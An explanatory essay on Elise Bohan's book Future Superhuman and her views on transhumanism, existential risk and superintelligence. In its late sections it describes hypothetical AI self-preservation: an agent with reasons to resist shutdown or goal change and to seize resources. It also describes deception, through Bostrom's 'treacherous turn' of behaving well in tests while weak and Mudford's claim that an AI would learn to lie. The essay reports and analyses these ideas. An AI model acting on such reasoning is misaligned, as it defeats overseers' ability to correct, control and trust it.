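# Elise Bohan on artificial intelligence, superintelligence and existential risk in Future Superhuman

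## Who Elise Bohan is and what Future Superhuman sets out to show

Elise Bohan is an Australian historian who writes about transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Her main work is *Future Superhuman: Our Transhuman Lives in a Make-or-Break Century*, which NewSouth published in 2022. In it, she argues that humanity will probably not survive its own technology unless people become more than human. She thinks advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, but that humanity will also need it to survive.

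Bohan trained in big history, or macrohistory, the study of the past from the origin of the universe to the present. Her doctoral supervisor at Macquarie University in Sydney was David Christian, who named the field. Macquarie awarded her the doctorate in 2018 for *A history of transhumanism* (Bohan, 2018), which she presents as the first book-length history of the subject. The 414-page thesis covers transhumanism's forerunners in the Scientific Revolution and the modern movements. It then argues for taking these movements seriously, mainly because transhumanist ideas and technologies have become basic features of the modern world. The journalist Tom Ough, whose book *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) tells the story of her later Oxford employer, recommends the thesis as "a rollicking history".

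A year after her doctorate, she wrote an essay for the Australian magazine Griffith Review, *On becoming posthuman* (Bohan, 2019). She opens by telling readers that their 185-millionth great-grandparents were fish and that their descendants will not be human forever. "Barring any major setbacks", she wrote, humans will become superhuman or will develop other forms of life that supersede them. By the time of the book, those possible setbacks had become central to her thinking. In a written interview, Booktopia's *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022), she said that the fate of intelligent life from Earth "hangs in the balance". She begins her second Griffith Review essay, *The transhuman era* (Bohan, 2023), by wondering whether AI has left her less than ten years to live. In a passage reprinted on the magazine's *Elise Bohan* page, she compares the story of the era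 to creation myths and religious tales of transcendence, with AI as the all-knowing power and digital immortality as a kind of salvation.

Only some of this material is freely available. The Griffith Review essays are both limited to subscribers after their opening paragraphs, and the free extracts from *Future Superhuman* cover the preface and most of the introduction. Macquarie's online repository gives the thesis's abstract and a list of its parts. The Booktopia interview is free to read in full, as are a scholarly paper on Nietzsche and RNZ's *Elise Bohan* (2022), a New Zealand radio station's interview write-up, which mixes her words with a reporter's paraphrase. Four recordings are also online: interviews with FUTURES Podcast (2022) and on Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Past and Future of Transhumanism* (2022), a panel with the sociologist Steve Fuller and the futurist Anders Sandberg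 in FUTURES Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future* (2023), and a debate with the writer Mary Harrington in UnHerd's *The transhumanism debate* (2023). Searches found nothing she has written on AI since 2023 and no news of her work since her Oxford institute closed.

### The vocabulary

Bohan takes her definition of transhumanism from the movement itself. In *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, which she wrote at Oxford, she quotes a 2003 statement by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He says transhumanists think it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with widely available technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Bohan gave a simpler explanation on RNZ, saying that humanists try to bring out the best in people through education and the arts, and that transhumanists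 want all of that too but also ask how much further gene editing and AI could go.

She dates the organised movement to about 1990 and names the philosopher Max More and the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil among its early voices. The desire for new capacities is much older, and Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, called it as ancient as the human species.

Her paper on Friedrich Nietzsche shows how strictly she uses the word "transhumanist", which she applies only to people who want to engineer better humans. Scholars had written at least eighteen articles and chapters on whether Nietzsche, with his ideal of a "Superman" who surpasses humanity, was a forerunner of the movement. Bohan accepts More's statement that Nietzsche influenced him directly. But she sees no strong evidence that Nietzsche thought of science and technology as the way to surpass humanity,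 so she calls him only a "weak proto-transhumanist".

A posthuman is a being too different from us to count as human. It may be a person whom technology has altered past recognition or a machine that was never a person. Bohan's 2019 essay covers both. Its title is about humans becoming posthuman, while its text also describes AI as humanity's "mind children", a phrase she takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. She calls the best of these futures "superhuman".

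An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The second could happen without anyone dying, for example if civilisation survived but could never progress again.

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Bohan chose not to treat it in detail in the book. Unaligned AI is AI whose goals or values conflict with those of the people it affects. Ough retells Bostrom's well-known example of a powerful system given the job of raising a paperclip factory's output. If the system can improve itself in pursuit of that goal, it ends up turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, even without malice. UNSW Press, which publishes the book under the NewSouth name, lists unaligned AI in its description of the book alongside global warming,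 nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

As the book went to press, Bohan joined the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as a senior research scholar. Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. James Martin, an entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of that gift initially funded a few FHI researchers for three years. In FHI's closing statement, its staff described a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who studied "big-picture questions for human civilization" while partly sheltered from ordinary academic pressures. They also mentioned, as Ough reports, "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed them.

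Transhumanism and the study of existential risk involved the same people there. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He and Sandberg, one of his earliest hires, had belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community that grew out of a movement More helped to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had also been a member. His excitement about the technology turned to terror, and he later wrote with Bostrom.

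The two subjects were also logically connected. According to Ough, by 2001 Bostrom was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. On this view, a catastrophe is terrible partly because it rules out a better-than-human future, and the better that future would have been, the greater the loss. Someone can fear extinction without hoping for a transhuman future, but Bohan does both, and her book makes more sense against that background than as a book about gadgets.

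In its early years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. It had a European Union project on improving cognition, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a paper on what it would take to emulate a whole human brain on a computer. The institute was already studying risk too, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and other dangers. When machine learning began to advance quickly in the early 2010s, the staff largely wound down the enhancement work, and a chapter on AI in Bostrom's next book grew until it became the whole book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Bohan therefore specialised in a subject that the institute had mostly put aside a decade before she arrived. Much of this history comes from insiders. Ough relies heavily on interviews with former staff, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future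 of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his own account "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

Bohan's Oxford post featured prominently in the book's publicity. One endorsement on the UNSW Press page cites it as a reason to think her unusually well placed "to assess the road ahead", and UnHerd called her an "Oxford University AI ethicist". But she wrote the introduction before she took up the post, and the book is not a product of the institute. She makes its claims about AI as a historian of ideas about technology.

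### Three theses

Bohan sets out three theses in the introduction to *Future Superhuman*: we already live in a transhuman era, we must stay on that path if we want a good and lasting future, and the transition will be rough.

Bohan calls the present century the "transhuman era". She thinks humans are already changing from a biological species into a hybrid with their technology. Her everyday evidence, in the RNZ interview, is the smartphone. Twenty years earlier, she said, people would have found the idea of walking around "tethered to this device" abhorrent, and now they cross the road without looking up from it. This is good evidence of dependence, but whether dependence makes people hybrids is partly a matter of how loosely one uses the word. If carrying a phone is enough, the era has plainly begun, but we learn little from that about where it leads.

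The claim that we must stay on the path differs from the others because it tells people what to do. Bohan told Booktopia that superhumanity is the "likely (and most sustainable) direction to aim for", at least for anyone who hopes to preserve what people love most about humanity. She lists sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity and innovation, but not the human body or the species. A likely future may arrive whether or not anyone aims for it, so its likelihood is not enough reason to aim for it. Her reason is that unaided human minds cannot cope with the dangers they have created, and most of the book's case depends on this. A reader could agree that technology is remaking human life, and that the process will hurt, and still conclude that we should slow down.

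Bohan expects the transition to be rough in several ways. She told RNZ that people can turn new technologies into weapons, and that not every possible intervention is a good one. She also expects disappointment, because new technologies go through cycles of hype and gloom. Her example in 2022 was self-driving cars, though she thought that progress in information technology was steady or accelerating beneath these cycles. She predicts that life extension will provoke strong revulsion, perhaps even protests, but that people will accept it fairly quickly, much as the fierce argument over stem cell research in the early 2000s died down.

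She supports that last prediction with in vitro fertilisation, antibiotics and Caesarean sections, all of which might have struck some of our ancestors as inhuman. But these are all technologies that people came to accept. Human reproductive cloning also met with revulsion, and many countries still ban it. Acceptance is common, but her examples cannot show that it is the usual outcome.

### Why this time is different

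Tool use is older than *Homo sapiens*, but Bohan argued in the 2019 essay that this century is a new era. She wrote that biological evolution is no longer the main driver of change in the biosphere. A toolmaking species has stumbled into holding "the evolutionary reins" and is slowly becoming aware of it. Most earlier changes in planetary and human history took many generations, if not millions or billions of years, whereas people now face the possibility of transcending human nature within a single lifetime.

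Technological change could now differ in kind, not just in speed, because of what the new tools act on. Ploughs and steam engines changed what people could do but left the people themselves much as they were. Gene editing can change the organism itself, and AI might surpass the human intelligence that produced these tools. This second possibility drew Bohan to the subject. She told Booktopia that she had noticed how fast computing power was growing and wondered what would happen when computers became smarter than people: "Wouldn't that change the whole game of what it means to be human?"

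Some of her own comparisons suggest the opposite. In the same interview she said that the biggest misconception about AI is the failure to see how general its uses are, and that it will end up like electricity, running unnoticed in hospitals, homes, research centres and trade networks. Electricity changed almost everything about daily life, but it did not produce a new kind of being. She also uses the medical examples on RNZ to reassure listeners that the next step resembles the last one.

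Both claims can be true, since people may get used to a real break as readily as they got used to antibiotics. But the familiar examples can support only the claim that people adapt. The claim about evolution depends on machines that outthink their makers, or humans deeply altered by technology. In 2022 both were still mostly prospects, so "already" seems premature.

### The big picture and the human story

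The introduction to *Future Superhuman* is subtitled "The big picture and the human story", and Bohan moves between the two throughout her interviews. The big picture is the big historian's view of how intelligence arose on Earth, what now threatens it, and what might come after humanity in its present form. The human story is what the transition does to people's work, love lives and families. Bohan told Booktopia that "the old life scripts feel like they're crumbling fast", referring to jobs, dating, sex, having children and the search for meaning.

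Her forecasts on the human side are fairly concrete. She expects:

- the nine-to-five job to decline, as economic growth comes to depend less on human labour;
- medicine to become more preventive and more closely fitted to the individual patient;
- fertility rates to go on falling around the world;
- AI friends and lovers to become common.

On RNZ she added that AI in finance and corporate administration could create enough wealth to make a universal basic income affordable, and that AI companions would be "a wonderful thing for aged care". She said this some months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. UNSW Press's description also covers changes to family life, including women freed from pregnancy, childbirth and breastfeeding, and a "global baby-bust" alongside a growing population of digital minds. Two chapters are called "The Future of Sex" and "The End of Having Babies".

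Bohan uses the big picture to explain the human story. She says the old scripts are failing because we are living through a major evolutionary transition. This causal claim is the weakest link between the two. Contraception, girls' schooling, the cost of housing and the move to cities can all help explain why people marry later and have fewer children, and none of them requires a species in transition. We would therefore expect birth rates to fall whether or not she is right.

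The choice of scale also affects what counts as a loss. The transition may be the main event in the life of a clerk whose job disappears, or of a couple who wanted children and had none, but it barely registers over the billions of years that a big historian surveys. On that scale, the remaining question is whether intelligence survives at all.

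## Why she thinks humanity needs more intelligence to survive

Bohan doubts that intelligent life on Earth will last much longer if humans have to protect it unaided. In *Future Superhuman* she pictures humanity as a ship heading for an iceberg, which stands for climate change, while the crew juggles grenades labelled nukes, pandemics and AI. The iceberg is slow and everyone can see it coming, but the grenades could go off at any moment.

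The book's introduction and her 2022 interviews supply the steps that lead from this picture to the need for better minds than ours:

1. Technologies that could destroy civilisation are multiplying.
2. Human minds evolved for a much simpler world and cannot manage these technologies for long.
3. Restraint alone will not hold.
4. More intelligence, in machines or in enhanced people, could manage them.
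5. So humanity must become more than human if it is to survive.

Bohan treats AI as both one of the threats and a source of the intelligence she thinks humanity needs to survive. She told RNZ that AI could be the best or the worst thing that ever happened to us. UNSW Press lists unaligned AI among existential crises and says in the same sentence that the only way out "is up", meaning more technology.

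### Which dangers matter most

Bohan thinks the real risk to humanity comes from human design flaws, though an asteroid could still wipe us out as one did the dinosaurs. On RNZ she pointed to nuclear weapons, AI, and cheap methods of engineering pathogens, which could cause pandemics that "would make Covid-19 look like a picnic".

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the chance that each of these dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

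| Danger | Place in Bohan's image | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Iceberg | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | Grenade | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Grenade | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | Grenade | 1 in 10 |

Ord estimated the combined risk from natural sources at about 1 in 10,000 and the total risk from all sources at 1 in 6. He asked readers to treat these figures as rough orders of magnitude, since they are one person's judgement and there are no past human extinctions to base them on. But he agrees with Bohan that humans create the main dangers.

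Ord ranks these risks very differently from Bohan's image, in which the three grenades look alike. He thinks AI is a hundred times more dangerous than either nuclear war or climate change. Bohan could agree with him about climate change, because she uses it mainly as her best example of people failing to act, and a problem can reveal a lot about human weakness without being likely to kill everyone. By 2023, when she published *The transhuman era*, she feared for her own life because of AI, not nuclear war, and wondered how long she had left to live.

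The ranking matters more for her remedy, because the danger from AI exists only if somebody builds it and so cannot be a reason for building it. (It could be a reason for a careful developer to build it before a careless one does, but that argument is about competition and would apply even if humans managed everything else very well.) Without AI, the risks on Ord's list total less than 10% over the century. Climate change contributes very little of this, and most of it comes from engineered pandemics and technologies that nobody has foreseen. Bohan's case for needing AI to survive is therefore mostly about those two risks, even though she usually illustrates it with the climate.

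### Whether people can manage on their own

"We are fundamentally very limited ape-brained creatures," Bohan told RNZ. She said that human minds suit a Palaeolithic environment, so people are bad at global diplomacy and will struggle with machines that make decisions in unfamiliar ways and that nobody can fully reverse-engineer. The sixth chapter of her book is titled "Unfit custodians of the future".

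Neil Mudford, in *AI, AI, Oh??*, a hostile review of the book, answers that people have not lived as they did in the Palaeolithic for more than ten thousand years. They invented new ways of living and, in most respects, adapted to them. This seems right but incomplete. Individual brains may have changed little, but writing, science, courts and treaties let many limited brains do together what none could do alone. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. Bohan needs to show that human institutions cannot cope, and facts about the evolution of the brain do not show this.

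Bohan said in 2022 that people have had nuclear weapons for only about seventy years and were very lucky to get through the Cold War. She does not believe they can keep such weapons indefinitely without disaster, especially while adding engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Her best example of why is that institutions have failed to act early on climate change.

The climate example has become weaker since then. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture updating his book, Ord (2024) judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because projected emissions were lower and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to them. Humans had acted on climate change, though late. The nuclear example has become stronger. Ord thought the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

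Countries have also shown some nuclear restraint. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom notes that nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki and that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He credits this partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. But Cold War arsenals peaked at some 70,000 warheads, and Bostrom, like Bohan, thinks luck played a large part. Luck is hard to tell from competence here because anyone who can look back on a dangerous period has survived it. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence that the period was safe.

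Bohan's conclusion that people are incapable of doing much better than their poor record is premature, because they have spent so little on trying. Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that humanity spends less than 0.001% of the world's annual output on work aimed specifically at reducing existential risks. He sees the same poor record, but he wants stronger international institutions and believes humanity may yet learn the self-control it needs. Bohan's worry about time is still reasonable, since institutions took decades to adapt to the atomic bomb and might not get decades to adapt to the next weapon.

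### What more intelligence would add

Bohan told Booktopia that the world has too many complex problems and not enough "bandwidth" to solve them, so we need to add more intelligence to the global system. She compares AI with electricity, which explains why she expects it to help with so many problems at once. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and lead to further inventions that depend on them.

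In the RNZ interview, Bohan said she expects AI to bring faster drug discovery, new industrial materials, better methods of farming and manufacturing, and new plans for geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. None of these requires a machine that surpasses people in everything. She told Booktopia that AI would transform research and economic growth even if such a machine is never built.

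The comparison with electricity also extends to harmful uses, since electricity powers weapons factories as well as hospitals. An AI system that helps one laboratory design a vaccine might help another design a pathogen, so a general increase in problem-solving ability helps attackers as well as defenders. Whether the world becomes safer depends on which side gains more, and for some weapons attackers have the easier job because defenders have to protect everyone.

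Hurricane forecasting is a more encouraging case. Google DeepMind has built an AI model that predicts hurricanes well, and by 2026 the US National Hurricane Center was using it alongside older methods. Better forecasts give people more time to leave, so here AI has reduced a danger by supplying intelligence that people lacked. But this is a fairly easy case, because hurricanes do not threaten humanity's survival or react to forecasts, and almost everyone wants the forecasters to succeed. The model is also narrow, so its success is no reason to think that the world needs a general superintelligence.

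Mudford argues that people rarely lack good advice. They knew decades ago what was warming the planet and what to do about it, but fossil fuels and agriculture were making too much money. He writes that "the will to change was not" there, and a cleverer adviser would have met the same resistance.

Bohan could reasonably reply, although Mudford does not mention it, that new technology can reduce the amount of will people need. If clean power costs less than coal, a government can cut emissions without asking voters to sacrifice much, and cheaper solar panels and batteries have already had some of this effect. AI that found better materials for both would help even if people stayed as selfish as they are now. The reply works less well for engineered pathogens, or for nuclear weapons, since the lack of a cheaper substitute is not why countries keep them.

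Bohan seems to think dangers like those call for a change of character. In a passage Mudford quotes from the end of her sixth chapter, she asks for help from minds "less tribal, myopic and self-interested than our own" and calls inventing them the century's most crucial task. These are mostly complaints about motives, and a brilliant person can still be tribal or self-interested. Making a mind more intelligent will not by itself make it kinder, so the argument that more intelligence could manage the dangers must also assume that the new minds would care about the right things. According to Mudford, Bohan accepts that the AI would have to be altruistic. He adds that nothing prevents other people from building a malevolent one, and that a species able to agree on a single benevolent AI could probably have solved its other problems without it.

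She also hopes that longer lives would improve people's motives. As Mudford describes her plan, people who expected to live for centuries would give more weight to distant consequences because they would have to live with them. That is plausible for slow dangers like global warming. But longer lives would do little to prevent an accident or stop one person who wanted to do harm, and they might keep bad rulers in office for a very long time.

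Even if humanity needs more intelligence, it does not follow that people must become more than human. Mudford asks why anyone who wanted better advice would build a new species when a few supercomputers might do. People could use AI for research, as they use telescopes, without changing themselves. Bohan therefore needs to argue either that unenhanced people would ignore or misuse the advice, or that they could not keep control of machines so much cleverer than themselves. The first argument depends again on the claim about human character. The second makes AI itself the reason for enhancement, and that reason would not apply if people chose not to build such machines.

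### More technology, or safer technology first

One objection, made in an article in the magazine New Philosopher, is that transhumanists want to solve global warming with more control over nature, when too much control over nature caused it. The article also describes a gloomier argument for the transhumanist answer from the writer Phillip Verdoux, who thinks humanity has gone too far to turn back and can save itself only by turning to technology. It can make sense to treat a technological problem with more technology. Catalytic converters, for example, reduce the pollution from engines. The important question is whether new inventions will remove more danger than they add, and Bostrom's paper offers a way to think about that.

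Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn.

He illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, so governments have materials they can try to control. If bombs were easy to make, a ban on nuclear physics would only delay attacks. Some students would work out the secret, other countries would find it independently, and people who wanted to destroy a city could do so. Before the 1930s, nobody knew whether nuclear bombs would be easy or hard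 to make.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of global output that lasts more than a decade, so the term includes catastrophes short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

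The paper supports Bohan's view that dangerous technologies will keep coming and that ordinary restraint may fail, but not her view that the underlying problem is a shortage of intelligence. That shortage is not among the paper's three conditions, and a planet of geniuses could meet all of them. They would also draw balls from the urn much faster than we do. Unless the extra intelligence goes into protection or better institutions, it could lead us to draw the black ball sooner.

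Bostrom's general remedy is far more preventive policing and far stronger global governance. He thinks full protection against inventions that let individuals kill millions would require real-time surveillance of everyone, perhaps starting before the invention exists. Many people would find that as alarming as anything Bohan proposes, and it makes her approach look more attractive. If new minds really were less tribal and selfish, the world might need less policing. But the change would have to reach almost everyone, since one unreformed person with an easy enough weapon could kill millions. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that require neither new minds nor universal surveillance. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine.

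The encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists "differential technological development" among Nick Bostrom's recommendations. This means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. A government following it would pay for rapid vaccine production and the detection of new diseases before it paid for easier ways to modify viruses. It would welcome the hurricane model and hesitate over a general system that could act on its own. Bohan's call for more technology needs an order in which to build things, and this principle provides one.

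### Now or later

The order matters a great deal for AI itself. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from Bohan.

Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 10% risk of human extinction each century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Suppose also that advanced AI would cut this risk to 1% per century, but building it carries a one-off extinction risk, *r*. Bohan quotes a warning from Yudkowsky that fits this gamble, and Mudford repeats it, that "the good guys have to get it right on the first try". If we build advanced AI at the start, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (1 − *r*) × 0.99¹⁰, or about 90% of (1 − *r*).

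Building AI improves the odds of survival over ten centuries if *r* is below about 61%, but over a single century only if *r* is below about 9%. Someone who cares equally about all future generations could therefore accept a worse-than-even chance of killing everyone alive, while someone who cares mainly about living people and their grandchildren should refuse any risk above about 9%. AI looks worth the risk largely because Bohan takes a long view, in which the fate of all intelligent life from Earth is at stake.

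The result also depends on how much AI reduces the other risks. If it only halved them, to 5% per century, the ten-century threshold would drop from 61% to about 42%, and the one-century threshold would drop to about 5%.

So far the choice has been between building AI now and never building it, but it could also be built later. Suppose a century of safety research would reduce the one-off risk of building it from 50% to 10%. Building immediately gives a 45% chance of surviving the ten centuries. Waiting raises that chance to 74%, even though it means another century at the old 10% risk. The survival argument may therefore support building AI eventually without supporting building it now.

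Waiting is not always better. In this example, an extra century without AI reduces our chance of survival by about 9%, so a delay helps only if it makes AI safer by enough to outweigh that loss. If the one-off risk from AI starts at 50%, the delay would have to bring it below 45%, which seems a modest goal for a hundred years of work. If the risk were already under 9%, waiting a century would lower our chance of survival even if it made AI perfectly safe. A delay also helps only if people use it to work on safety and nobody else builds the dangerous version in the meantime.

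## Superintelligence and a future without Homo sapiens

Whether advanced AI is worth its risks depends partly on what we count as surviving. Bohan does not insist that *Homo sapiens* survive, and the introduction to *Future Superhuman* describes a good future in which our species is gone. But she also says in the introduction that the book does not explore artificial superintelligence in detail. She sets aside several related topics, including mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer) and singletons (Bostrom's name for world orders with a single decision-maker at the top).

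Her first reason is that worlds shaped by superintelligent minds lie beyond our present understanding. She calls superintelligence an "event horizon subject", after the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. Her second reason is that these worlds are too remote for readers new to the field. She repeated the first reason when Booktopia asked what a superhuman future might look like, saying that "our human frameworks break down" when we try to imagine one.

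The second reason is sensible for a popular book. The first weakens her own argument, because if nobody can picture a superhuman world, it is hard to know that people should aim for one. She could answer that we can know something about a mind without following its thoughts. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict that the grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. But the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, whereas a superintelligence's goal is uncertain.

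The topics she sets aside also matter for the futures she describes. Her worst case, an AI that ruled the world, would be a singleton. Mudford also quotes a passage from late in the book in which she expects a "post-biological" world, where people have digital minds and bodies and virtual experiences. That forecast is hard to judge without asking whether anyone can upload a mind and whether the result would be the same person.

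### The worst case

Bohan warns in the introduction that AI may develop motives and values that are incompatible with ours. In her worst case, an AI is in charge and does not share human values or care about humans. An AI could also fail in only one of these ways. It might care about humans without sharing their values, and keep them safe and comfortable like animals in a good zoo. Or it might share our love of discovery but see no reason to keep us around.

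The best-known argument for taking this danger seriously is Bostrom's. He made it in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and again in *Superintelligence*. The two-part reasoning that follows is his, not a quotation from Bohan.

He calls the first part the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He argues that almost any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. That goal looks stupid to us, but the machine would not be mistaken about how to achieve it.

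The second part, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is about what an agent needs to achieve its goal. The pi machine could calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It would calculate fewer if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. An agent trying to cure a disease or make paperclips would have the same reasons to gather resources and resist interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

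Together, the two parts explain how an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, but they do not show that disaster is likely. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. Developers do not choose goals at random, and a system that learns from human writing may pick up something close to human values. An agent also has less reason to seize resources if its goal is modest or if it cares about people's consent. A machine only somewhat stronger than its rivals may do better by trading with them than by fighting. The argument is strongest for an AI powerful enough to ignore everyone else, which is the kind Bohan has in mind.

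Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then act on it. Bostrom replies that a machine might be very good at planning and still not care about moral truths, even if it knew them. This is easier to accept because his definition of intelligence leaves out moral wisdom. But that definition is the relevant one, because the machine's skill at planning would make it hard to stop.

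The pi machine complicates Bohan's hope, described earlier, of inventing minds less "tribal, myopic and self-interested" than ours, because it has none of these faults and could still be her worst case. It belongs to no tribe, plans centuries ahead, and protects itself only so that it can compute more digits.

People might not notice the problem in time. Mudford points out that children learn to lie at about three, and he argues that a general AI learning from experience would also find lying useful, even if it started out altruistic. Bostrom calls a related danger the "treacherous turn". An AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since its developers would otherwise change it or shut it down. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it becomes weaker as the machine gets better at recognising tests.

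### The best case

In Bohan's best case, "humans are done" by 2100, but humanity and intelligence go on. She had already written about this idea in her 2019 essay, which borrows the phrase "mind children" from Moravec, who popularised it in a 1988 book of that name. Bohan quotes his prediction that machines will grow as complex as we are and eventually become "something transcending everything we know". She writes that they will be our "post-biological offspring" and that we, "their human parents, will fade".

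Moravec meant the comparison with children seriously. In his later book *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute. The comparison makes replacement sound natural and even generous, since parents generally hope their children will outlive them and do better.

But the comparison with parents and children assumes much of what Bohan would need to show. Human children resemble their parents because they inherit their genes and grow up in their care, but a machine need not resemble anyone. Parents also die of old age, not because their children displace them. And "fade" could describe very different events, from a slow fall in the birth rate to a massacre.

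Bohan's book adds another route, which may involve no separate children. In the opening pages, as quoted by Mudford, she says that within our lifetime we could "merge" with AI far smarter than we are. We could also conquer ageing and leave behind the "crudest and cruellest" remnants of our evolutionary programming. We ourselves would change, but she says the result would be so much more than human that we would have to call it posthuman.

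### Why replacement need not count as extinction

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a 2013 paper he specified its potential for *desirable* development. Neither definition mentions *Homo sapiens*. If machines built on Earth replaced us, intelligent life from Earth would still exist, and it might achieve more than we could. The replacement would be an existential catastrophe only if what followed was bad enough.

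Bohan uses almost the same language. She told Booktopia that "earth-originating-intelligent-life" was at stake this century. Even if we define existential risk partly as human extinction, her best case falls outside the definition as long as "human" includes our heirs, and she already treats the end of humans as compatible with the survival of humanity. Ord similarly says in *The Precipice* that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create.

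These definitions sensibly avoid implying that a parent who used gene editing to give a child a much longer life would be contributing, however slightly, to a catastrophe. But they can't settle whether a given replacement of humanity is acceptable. If machines killed eight billion people and then built a flourishing civilisation, it would be the worst crime in history, even though Bostrom's definition might not count it as an existential catastrophe.

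### Four ways humans could end

Bohan lists the five things people love most about humanity. The table shows which of them would last in each of four possible futures.

| Future | Sentience | Intelligence | Exploration | Curiosity | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People change gradually, by choice | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Conscious machines that share our values succeed us | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
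| Capable machines with no experience succeed us | Lost | Kept | Kept | Doubtful | Kept |
| Conscious machines replace us against our will | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Gradual change is the easiest to accept. In an essay quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, Bostrom asks readers to imagine having just celebrated their 170th birthday and feeling stronger than ever. If everyone kept improving in this way, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone dying or losing anything they wanted to keep.

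It could still go wrong in two ways. People might accept a series of small changes that add up to one they would have refused at the start. For example, they could remove grief, then boredom, and find that they had lost curiosity too, since boredom is part of what makes people look for something new. The choice might also be less free than it seems. If employers hire only enhanced workers, people could still refuse enhancement, but they would be shut out of jobs, much as people who can't read are shut out of many jobs today.

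Conscious machines that share our values come closest to Moravec's picture. If humans lived out good lives and left the future to these machines, all five of Bohan's values would continue. Mudford doubts that this would save humanity. He thinks a superior AI species would become our overlords, and that people would become servants or an "evolutionary backwater", if they did not vanish altogether. Whether that happens depends on which values the machines share. Humans have conquered people who shared their love of exploration, so the machines would also need to share our concern for human beings.

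The philosopher G. A. Cohen made an argument in another context that raises a deeper objection. He thought we have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if we could replace it with something slightly better. Few people would trade their own child for a cleverer one. If he is right, the end of humanity would be a loss even if better minds replaced it. Bohan's list does not account for that loss because it contains only qualities that other beings could have. Cohen's argument gives a reason for humans to continue alongside their heirs, but it does not show that the heirs would be bad.

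A future of capable machines that experience nothing might look like a success in almost every way from the outside. The machines might cross the galaxy and invent things we cannot imagine, but nobody would enjoy any of it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares such a society to "a Disneyland without children". The machines could be curious only if curiosity is a habit of seeking information rather than a feeling.

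Bohan's own list includes sentience, so this future fails by her criteria. But when Booktopia asked what excited her most about a superhuman future, she answered, "The proliferation of higher forms of intelligence," and by that measure alone the empty civilisation would be a great success.

It may also be hard to tell whether the machines were conscious. Functionalists think that a machine organised in the right way would be conscious, whatever it was made of. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, however intelligently it behaved. Asking the machines would not settle the question, because a system that had learned from human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had them. This is a strong reason not to hand the world over to machines before we understand consciousness better,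 since the mistake might be permanent and might leave no conscious beings.

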